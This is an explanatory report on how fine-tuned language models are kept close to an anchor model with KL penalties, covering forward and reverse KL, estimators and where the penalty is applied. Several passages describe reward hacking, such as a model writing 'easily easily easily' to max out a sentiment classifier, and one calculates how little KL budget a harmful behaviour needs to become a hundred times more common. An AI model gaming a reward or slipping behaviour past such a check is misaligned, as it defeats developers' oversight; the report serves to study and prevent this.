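# What a fine-tuned model should stay close to, and how closeness is measured

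## What does it mean to keep a fine-tuned model close to another model?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained at length on general text. Developers fine-tune models to make them answer questions, refuse dangerous requests, solve mathematics problems or follow a company's format. Every fine-tuning run also changes the model in ways the developers did not intend. To limit these changes, many training recipes include a penalty for distance from an earlier model. This report calls that earlier model the anchor, though papers mostly call it the reference model. Drift is any change relative to the anchor, whether intended or not.

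Such a term takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which earlier model to use and how to define the distance between two neural networks, because reasonable definitions can give very different results.

### The models that training leaves behind

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly web text. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not consistently respond with an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders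 and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example answers and train the model to predict them token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. The result is called the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

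Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

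Each stage ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and every checkpoint is a candidate anchor. The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what these stages change inside models, lists the checkpoints of several open models. OLMo 2 7B has a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final RLVR model. For the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning came before DPO, and another alignment stage followed. Three separate training paths start from the OLMo 3 7B base model. One of them, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning without SFT, so it has no SFT model to stay close to. Some 2026 recipes branch even more. Lambert describes pipelines that train a set of specialists from one SFT model (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra). A last stage merges their skills into a single model, so "the previous model" could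 refer to any of several models.

Outsiders have fewer models to choose from than the developer, because they can only use released ones. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every intermediate checkpoint, which is unusual. *Olmo 3* also notes that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so nobody outside Alibaba can keep a fine-tuned model close to that base model.

### Outputs, activations and weights

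Two networks can resemble each other in their outputs, their activations, or their weights. Activations are the intermediate values that each layer computes for a particular input. Weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same whatever the input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey measures of similarity between outputs, which they call functional similarity, and between activations, which they call representational similarity.

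The simplest distance between two models' weights is the sum of the squared differences between each weight of the policy and the corresponding weight of the anchor. The same calculation works for activations if both models have read the same text. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called LDIFS, which compares the two models' residual streams (the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its result) at every fifth layer and every token position.

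Outputs are probabilities, and the standard measure for those is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, and an anchor that gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Reverse KL puts the policy first, so it averages over the answers the policy gives:

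KL(policy || anchor) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

Forward KL puts the anchor first and averages over the answers the anchor gives:

KL(anchor || policy) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The gap widens as the policy becomes more certain of A.

| Policy's probability of A | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
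| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

As the policy's probability of giving answer B approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while forward KL grows without limit because the anchor still gives B half the time. Reverse KL is larger when the policy adopts an answer the anchor rarely gives. If the anchor gives B a probability of 0.01 and the policy raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL therefore most heavily penalizes adopting answers that were improbable under the anchor, while forward KL does so for dropping answers that were likely. Mathematicians call KL a "divergence" because a true distance would be the same in both directions, though most people in the field still say "KL distance". *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning code handles the KL term, describes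 reverse KL as the traditional choice.

KL can't be computed exactly for answers of several hundred tokens, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. The usual shortcut, as Lambert explains in a chapter on regularization, is to sample answers from the policy, compute each answer's log probability under both models, and average the differences. In the two-answer example with the policy at 0.9, a sampled A contributes +0.59 and a sampled B contributes −1.61, so a single sample can be negative even though the true average cannot. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so a KL figure per answer is not comparable to one per token.

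### One objective, four choices

Nearly every method of anchoring fits one template:

total loss = task loss + β × distance(policy, anchor)

Training minimizes the task loss plus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In SFT, the task loss measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the expected reward, so researchers usually flip the signs and maximize expected reward minus β times KL.

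The two-answer example shows how β limits the policy's movement. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B has a reward of 0. Raising the policy's probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected reward by 0.4 and the reverse KL penalty by 0.37β, so it lowers the total loss if β is below about 1.09. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the expected reward by only 0.09 and the penalty by another 0.27β, so it lowers the loss only if β is below about 0.33. With a β of 0.5, the first change lowers the loss and the second raises it, even though A is the better answer.

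The template leaves four choices open, one of which is the space in which to measure distance. Kaczér and colleagues give KL and LDIFS versions that differ only in the distance term. The best-known version that measures distance between weights is elastic weight consolidation. It multiplies each squared weight change by an entry of the Fisher matrix, which estimates how strongly that weight affects the outputs.

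The anchor is the model that the fine-tuned model is kept close to. Lambert reports that it is most often the SFT model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR with a penalty that ties the policy to the base model. Some methods change the anchor during training.

Comparing outputs or activations also requires choosing input texts, which a plain distance between weights does not. The choice matters because a model that stays close on those texts may not stay close on others. Kaczér and colleagues measure KL on the same data they train on. CoKL, a method from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), draws one batch of prompts for the task and a separate batch for the KL penalty.

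The last choice is the strength of the penalty. A β of 0.1 on a KL term is not comparable to a β of 0.1 on squared activations, because the quantities they multiply have different units and sizes. Even among KL penalties, β does not fully determine the effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the formula for estimating KL, and whether the code adds the penalty to the reward or to the loss, as separate choices that can affect stability and results. Some recent RLVR work argues for setting β to zero.

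### What the anchor is for

Developers anchor models for at least three reasons, which tend to run together because the same line of code can serve all of them.

The oldest reason to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original is to prevent forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) sorts earlier remedies by whether they constrain weights, internal features or outputs. In reinforcement learning on language models, though, practitioners first used the KL penalty to stabilise training and prevent reward hacking. According to the paper, they noticed incidentally that it also reduced forgetting.

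Reward hacking is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A reward model is a proxy for what the developers want, and it was trained on only certain kinds of answers. Its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those, so optimising for the score will produce bad text that scores well. Lambert's examples of failed runs include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the statistical reason to anchor a fine-tuned model to another model is to keep it near the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on.

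The third reason is to preserve the effects of earlier alignment training, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting ignorance. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models that had already had alignment training on mathematics and programming, which have no obvious connection to alignment. After SFT, scores on the alignment benchmarks had moved by about five percentage points on average, some up and some down. The effects can be far worse when the new data is itself harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing code with hidden security holes, also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions.

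There is no reason to expect one setting to serve all three purposes. The base model is a sensible anchor for preserving what pretraining taught, but it can't help preserve refusals it never learned. For preventing reward hacking, the natural anchor is the model whose answers resemble those the reward model was trained on, usually the SFT model. The relevant inputs also differ, because a policy hacks its reward on the training prompts, while forgetting shows up on tasks that may be absent from the training data.

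Different purposes can also require protecting different answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* splits forward KL into three parts, which measure changes in the total probability of a correct answer, the mix among correct answers and the mix among wrong ones. If the anchor answers correctly 30% of the time and training raises the policy to 90%, the first part alone is 1.03 nats, so the ordinary penalty counts improvement as distance. CoKL keeps only the part for the mix among correct answers, which makes sense for limiting forgetting. But it needs a reliable way to check which answers are correct, and developers lack one where reward hacking is the main worry.

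Elcock and colleagues found that a KL penalty during SFT pulled alignment scores back towards their starting values, whether the change had been for the better or for the worse. Kaczér and colleagues point out that the penalty applies regardless of the type of change, so it can interfere with a harmless new task that calls for very different behaviour.

### When the measures disagree

Two networks can be far apart in weights and still behave identically. The standard demonstration goes back to Hecht-Nielsen (1990), and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives it alongside many related ones. A small example network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the resulting value by an outgoing weight before passing it to the output. The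 first unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 1 gives hidden values of 2 and 0, and an output of 2.

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, leaves the output the same for every input, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. But the swap changes the list of weights from (2, 1, −1, 3) to (−1, 3, 2, 1), a squared distance of 26. Setting all four weights to zero would wreck the network, yet it moves them a squared distance of only 15.

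Language models have this property too. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes it for the feed-forward layers inside a transformer. The swap's effect on an activation distance depends on where one measures the activations. The hidden values change places, from (2, 0) to (0, 2) in the small example. The residual stream receives only their weighted sum, which the swap leaves unchanged, so LDIFS would be zero.

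Even when the order of units is ignored, two networks can be close in their outputs and far apart in their activations, or the reverse. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines which inputs a network represents as similar to which others, a pattern that doesn't depend on the order of the units. Adding, duplicating and rescaling units produced small networks that compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated patterns, and also networks that compute different functions with closely matching patterns. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a class of models that includes ordinary language models, any limit on KL divergence, however small, is met by some pair of models whose internal representations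 no linear transformation can match up.

These proofs show that such pairs exist, but fine-tuning usually starts at the anchor and moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to arrive at a shuffled copy. How much the measures disagree along a real training path has to be measured. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) reports changes in both weights and outputs for a small image classifier trained from scratch. Between one pass through the data and the next, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training. Measured from the starting point, which is more like an anchor, they rose together, but the amount of output change per unit of weight change varied over training.

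## What does a penalty on output probabilities preserve?

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty began with *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which used it to improve a network that writes melodies. The recurrent network had learned from existing music to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. The paper added reinforcement learning with rewards for following rules of music theory. Those rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, and training on them alone could overwrite what the network had learned from music. To prevent this, the paper maximised reward minus the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, an objective taken from a branch of control theory. It also applied the method to a network that writes drug-like molecules as strings of characters.

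They also tried a simpler fix, adding the frozen copy's log probability to the reward. The best policy under that reward always plays the highest-scoring note. Subtracting the full KL divergence also rewards entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over several notes, so the best policy keeps some variety.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to OpenAI's GPT-2 in an early form of RLHF. From each answer's reward they subtracted β × ln(policy's probability / anchor's probability), which averages out to β times the reverse KL. They used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the human labelers judged only style, so the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent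 and on topic. Without it, a model rewarded by a sentiment classifier wrote strings of words like "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus still produced gibberish.

In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, which made them hard to compare. The controller raised β by 2% at each update where the measured KL was at least 20% above the target, and lowered it by 2% where the KL was at least 20% below. Smaller errors gave proportionally smaller changes. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, for continuations of about 24 tokens.

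*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used a per-token penalty for diverging from the SFT model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Controllers that adjust the penalty's coefficient, β, during training have since become less common. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, practice has returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty at all in many RLVR recipes.

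### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, the objective has an exact solution. Write r(y) for the reward of answer y. Training maximises the policy's average of

r(y) − β × ln( policy(y) / anchor(y) )

Now define a target distribution. Multiply the anchor's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

target(y) = anchor(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

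Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln( target(y) / anchor(y) ) + β × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the anchor and leaves

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(policy || target)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore the target, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference.

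Suppose the anchor gives answer B 1% of the time and answer A 99% of the time, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's. With β = 1, the odds of B over A rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and B's probability rises from 1% to 2.7%. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, about 148, and B's probability rises to 60%. The reverse KL from the anchor is 0.01 nats in the first case and 2.09 in the second.

Under the best policy, the odds between any two answers are the anchor's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). The penalty therefore preserves the anchor's odds between answers with equal reward. For example, if the anchor solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, and a checker rewards both equally, the best policy also uses algebra twice as often.

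Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, contrast this with training on reward alone, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They point out that this loss of variety is undesirable even with a perfect reward, and that better exploration would not prevent it. In their reading, the anchor is a prior belief about what text should look like, exp(r/β) is evidence, and the target is the Bayesian posterior. This separates choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. They concede that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward in RLHF runs has grown roughly in line with the square root of the KL.

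The penalty also preserves habits the developers dislike. If the anchor misbehaves in 1% of its answers and the reward for misbehaving is 1 lower, training with a β of 1 lowers the rate only to 0.37%. No finite reward brings it to zero. For absolute rules, such as never using a curse word, Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which gives forbidden text a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

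A training run may stop short of the optimum. With a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward achievable at each KL by sampling many continuations from the anchor and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, their policies still earned much less than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses the penalty for a model that learns to find paths. Without the penalty, the variety of paths keeps shrinking during training. The penalty stops the probability of alternative steps from falling towards zero, but lowers accuracy on the training problems. The paper concludes that the penalty helps generalisation when the anchor, here the base model, is already capable, but can hinder learning when that model is weak.

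### What a small budget permits

Reverse KL weights each change by how often the policy gives the answer, so behaviour that stays fairly rare is cheap. Suppose the anchor gives a harmful kind of answer 0.1% of the time, and fine-tuning raises that to 10% without changing anything else. The cost is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.461 − 0.094 ≈ 0.37 nats per answer

The behaviour has become a hundred times more common, but the KL divergence has increased by less than half a nat. Raising the behaviour's frequency only to 1% would add 0.014 nats, which would be hard to notice on a training chart.

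If the anchor shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy can show it every time at a KL divergence of −ln p from the anchor. Ziegler's target of six nats is enough for the policy to always show a behaviour that the anchor shows once in 400 answers, and the target of ten nats is enough for one that the anchor shows once in 22,000. Targets that look modest for a 24-token continuation therefore allow a complete change in what the model talks about.

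The reward must still favour the harmful answers, but its advantage can be small. By the formula for the optimum, raising their probability from 0.1% to 10% takes a reward advantage of 4.7 × β. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 to train a model that summarised news articles, and scaled the reward so that its standard deviation over the anchor's own answers was 1. An advantage of 0.47, about half a standard deviation, would have been enough.

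If the anchor gives an answer exactly zero probability, any use of it makes reverse KL infinite, so the penalty rules it out. But language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, and raising a one-in-a-billion behaviour to 10% would add only about 1.7 nats to the KL. The stronger barrier is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy produces, and a one-in-a-billion answer is unlikely to turn up in a run of 2 million samples. Training on data that contains the answer, as in SFT, removes that barrier.

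A model's output can change greatly while the penalty is working, as a bug at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model sought the lowest ratings while the penalty still pulled it towards natural language. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The penalty preserved fluent English, but it did not measure how bad the content was.

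Raising β does not reliably preserve abilities either. After RLHF, InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. In the InstructGPT experiments, a larger β cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on those two tests. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training restored them with little loss of reward. One likely reason the penalty fell short is that it compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, which were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers.

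### Reverse and forward KL

At the optimum, equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds from the anchor, yet many RLVR runs lose variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation for the case where correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. As β shrinks, the target approaches the anchor restricted to its correct answers, which a real network usually can't match exactly. Reverse KL heavily penalizes any probability left on wrong answers but only lightly penalizes dropping some correct ones. The policy therefore concentrates on a few kinds of answer that it almost always gets right.

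Forward KL makes it expensive to drop answers the anchor often gives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how RLVR models settle on a single strategy, derives the optimum when forward KL replaces reverse KL in the penalty:

policy(y) = β × anchor(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

Here λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with B at 1% and an advantage of 1, the two penalties give quite different policies.

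| β | B's share, reverse KL | B's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

Forward KL lets the rare answer grow much more than reverse KL does when the penalty is strong, but keeps more of the common answer when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, the common answer, A, still has a probability of 10% under forward KL and less than 0.5% under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore helps preserve what the anchor often does, but is less effective than reverse KL at keeping its rare behaviours rare. Raising the harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.10 nats to forward KL, about a quarter of what it adds to reverse KL.

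Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety either. The same study proves that one strategy can still dominate if its reward advantage is large enough relative to β. If the anchor uses the best strategy half the time, the combined probability of all the others falls below 1% when the advantage reaches about 50 × β under forward KL, or 4.6 × β under reverse KL.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, where their analysis finds that forward KL causes forgetting and reverse KL doesn't. They model a policy's answers as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour, each a Gaussian with the same spread. The old behaviour has share w in the policy and would ideally have share α. They call it mass forgetting when w falls to zero, even though the model could still represent the old behaviour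 perfectly.

The calculation is simplest when the clouds don't overlap. If both behaviours already have the right shape, only the share remains to be learned, and the two objectives are

forward KL to the new data = −ln(1 − w)

reverse KL to the ideal mixture = w × ln(w/α) + (1 − w) × ln( (1 − w)/(1 − α) )

The forward objective is smallest at w = 0, so training removes the old behaviour entirely, while the reverse objective is smallest at w = α. The paper proves the same two outcomes for overlapping clouds.

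However, the objectives differ in their targets as well as their direction. The forward one uses only new data, while the reverse one's target already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion. Forward KL to the ideal mixture is also smallest at w = α, according to the paper's own formula. The outcome here depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour. The paper's result on replay fits this, since forward KL settles at w = λ when a fraction λ of the training examples show the old behaviour.

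The proof therefore describes SFT on new data well, since Lambert shows that SFT minimises forward KL towards that data. It isn't an argument against a forward KL penalty towards the anchor, because that penalty averages over the anchor's own answers, which include the old behaviour. The proof's favourable result for reinforcement learning is also conditional, because developers don't set the share α directly. With a KL penalty, the target is the anchor reweighted by exp(r/β). If the old behaviour's reward is lower by 1 on the training prompts and β is 0.2, its odds are 148 times lower in the target than in the anchor.

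When the old behaviour already has the right shape, training with reverse KL barely disturbs it, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the clouds move apart. But this training uses the policy's own samples. If the old behaviour's share has fallen to 1%, a batch of 32 answers has a 72% chance of containing no example of it, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that adding old examples to each batch, with weights that correct for the addition, prevents this without changing the objective.

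Two comparisons in training runs favour forward KL over reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested both as penalties in RLVR. Models trained with reverse KL settled on one style of solution and did even worse on problems outside the training domain, while forward KL kept several styles. The paper likens the forward penalty to rehearsal, because the policy keeps practising on a stored set of the original model's answers. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Adding a term that shifts probability away from the likeliest tokens raised reverse KL to 42.5% and made almost no difference to forward KL. Much of forward KL's advantage in that setting therefore seems to come from keeping the policy's choices varied,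 which other methods can also do.

### How the estimate changes the penalty

Many codebases written to penalise reverse KL do something else, because of how they estimate it from sampled answers. Let w be the anchor's probability of a sampled answer divided by the policy's. Three estimators are common, all described by John Schulman in a 2020 blog post:

K1 = −ln w

K2 = ½ × (ln w)²

K3 = w − 1 − ln w

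K1 is the plain difference in log probability, and it averages to the true KL. K2 is slightly off on average. K3 also averages to the true KL, but unlike K1, it is never negative, even for a single answer. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, uses K3 for this reason.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small weight changes raise or lower it, and an accurate estimate of reverse KL can still have the wrong gradient. Reverse KL depends on the weights partly through which answers the policy samples. When the estimate goes straight into the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed and leaves out that dependence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers.

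We can calculate the effect for the earlier two-answer example, in which the policy's probability of A has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The gradients below are with respect to the policy's log-odds of A, and a positive gradient means training pulls the policy back towards the anchor.

| Quantity in the loss | Average value (nats) | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| K1 | 0.37 | 0 |
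| K2 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| K3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Exact forward KL | 0.51 | 0.40 |

K1 equals reverse KL on average, but its gradient averages to zero, so it doesn't pull the policy toward the anchor. The anchor's term in K1 doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it vanishes on differentiation, and the remaining term averages to zero because probabilities must sum to one. K2 has the correct gradient for reverse KL, though its value is wrong. K3 has the value of reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL, so developers who use it in the loss are training with a forward penalty while their charts show reverse KL.

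The difference between K2 and K3 matters for rare behaviour. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard each estimator pushes on a single sampled answer. For K2 the push is −ln w, which keeps growing as the policy overuses an answer the anchor seldom gives. For K3 it is 1 − w, which never exceeds 1. When the harmful behaviour goes from 0.1% to 10%, w is 0.01, so K2 pushes down on each harmful sample with a strength of 4.6 and K3 with 0.99. When the policy almost never gives an answer that the anchor often gives, w is high and K3 can produce very large updates.

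The older method, used in InstructGPT, avoids the problem by subtracting K1 from the reward. The algorithm then accounts for the penalty when it adjusts the probabilities of the sampled answers, which yields the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss have the same average gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that K3 gives a biased gradient whether it is in the reward or the loss.

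Reusing samples from a slightly older policy introduces another error. Liu and colleagues correct it by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. They say that implementations with the KL term in the loss commonly omit this weighting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that K2 also becomes biased when samples are reused this way, though generally less than K1 or K3. It suggests an estimator with K3's value and K2's gradient.

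Liu and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.5. The run with K1 in the loss was almost the same as one with no penalty. K2 and K3 both limited how far the policy moved and lowered its reward, but K2 kept it closer to the anchor, with steadier rewards and slightly more varied output. The test covered only one small model with a strong penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that in the studies it cites, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a large relative margin on tests outside the training domain. It advises developers to record which estimator they used and where they put it.

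### Whole answers or single tokens

A penalty on output probabilities can apply to an answer as a whole or to each token separately, and the two aren't equivalent. Suppose the anchor and the policy both open with "Sure" half the time, but what the policy writes after "Sure" is very unlike the anchor's text. A sequence-level penalty makes "Sure" less likely, because it penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. A token-level penalty compares the models at each position, given the text so far, so it doesn't push down the probability of "Sure" and acts only on the later tokens.

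Only the sequence-level gradient is the gradient of the objective whose optimum is the anchor times exp(r/β). Tang and Munos describe the token-level version as a partial gradient at best. The closed-form solution, including its guarantee that equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds, is therefore only a rough guide to what GRPO and similar algorithms produce.

Zhang and Ba nonetheless recommend the token-level penalty for long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. In their search-engine task, GRPO with its usual token-level penalty reached 31.2% average accuracy. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and an anchor that moves with the policy, reached 10.6%. A token-level penalty with a moving anchor reached 34.8%. WARP was designed as a complete recipe for RLHF, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. Noise may explain some of it, because in an answer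 of thousands of tokens, a sequence-level penalty adds up thousands of random log ratios and assigns the sum to the early tokens.

Token-level estimates are also noisy when they use only the token the policy sampled. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the code can average over all of them instead. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives such estimators for both the KL and its gradient. Memory is the obstacle because the calculation needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and current vocabularies hold 130,000 to 260,000 tokens.

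Zhang and Ba's compromise computes the KL exactly for the most likely tokens, 32 in their main runs, and estimates the rest from one extra sample. This gave the 42.3% accuracy for forward KL, against 34.8% for K3 with the same kind of moving anchor. K3's gradient already equals forward KL's on average, so the 7.5-point improvement came mainly from measuring the same penalty with less noise. Without the estimate for the remaining tokens, accuracy fell only to 42.2%.

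## On which prompts and tokens should closeness be enforced?

Training a model on one kind of prompt also shifts its answers to others, because all its answers come from the same weights. A penalty on output probabilities resists only the shifts that show up on the text where the training code computes it. Developers can take the prompts for the penalty from the new task, from unrelated material, or from a small set that represents the behaviour they want to keep.

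### Prompts from the new task

The training data is the easiest place to compute the penalty, because the model is processing that text anyway. It is also where the penalty conflicts most directly with learning. Suppose SFT teaches the model to give answer A to a prompt, and the anchor gives A only 1% of the time. The loss on that prompt is

−ln(policy's probability of A) + β × KL(policy || anchor)

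With β = 1, the loss is smallest when the policy gives A 28% of the time, so more training won't help. With β = 0.1, it is smallest at 99.6%. If the code computes the penalty on a different prompt, where nothing needs to change, a network with enough capacity can minimize both terms at once.

*APO* (2025), a study of reasoning in models that take images as well as text, compared GRPO with and without the KL penalty. The model learned faster without the penalty and did better at most steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, but it did consistently better on general benchmarks with the penalty. So a penalty on the task's prompts can protect other abilities, which fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that KL measured on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. But a KL penalty on the training data can also prevent a model from learning the new task, as Kaczér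 and colleagues found with an arithmetic task.

### Old text mixed into training

InstructGPT was an early attempt to guard other behaviour with separate text. The objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* adds a third term to the reward and the KL penalty:

γ × ln(policy's probability of pretraining text)

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting random samples from GPT-3's pretraining data well. OpenAI set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and used about two million pretraining examples, eight for every answer in the reinforcement learning. The table gives the largest model's scores when each prompt includes a few worked examples.

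| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without the mix | RLHF with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The mix recovered most of the lost ability, though the DROP score without worked examples rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. It also brought back some of GPT-3's faults. In the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), the share of true answers on TruthfulQA fell from 55% to 30%, about the same as for GPT-3 at that size. Training on web text again is a plausible cause, since it contains many of the misconceptions this test asks about.

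Stronger KL penalties failed to restore performance on DROP and SQuAD, even with β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value, and with the pretrained GPT model as the anchor. So neither a weak penalty nor an unsuitable anchor can be the whole explanation. The paper concludes that the pretraining text was critical. But the comparison changed both the text and the kind of loss, so it doesn't show how well a KL penalty on pretraining text would have worked.

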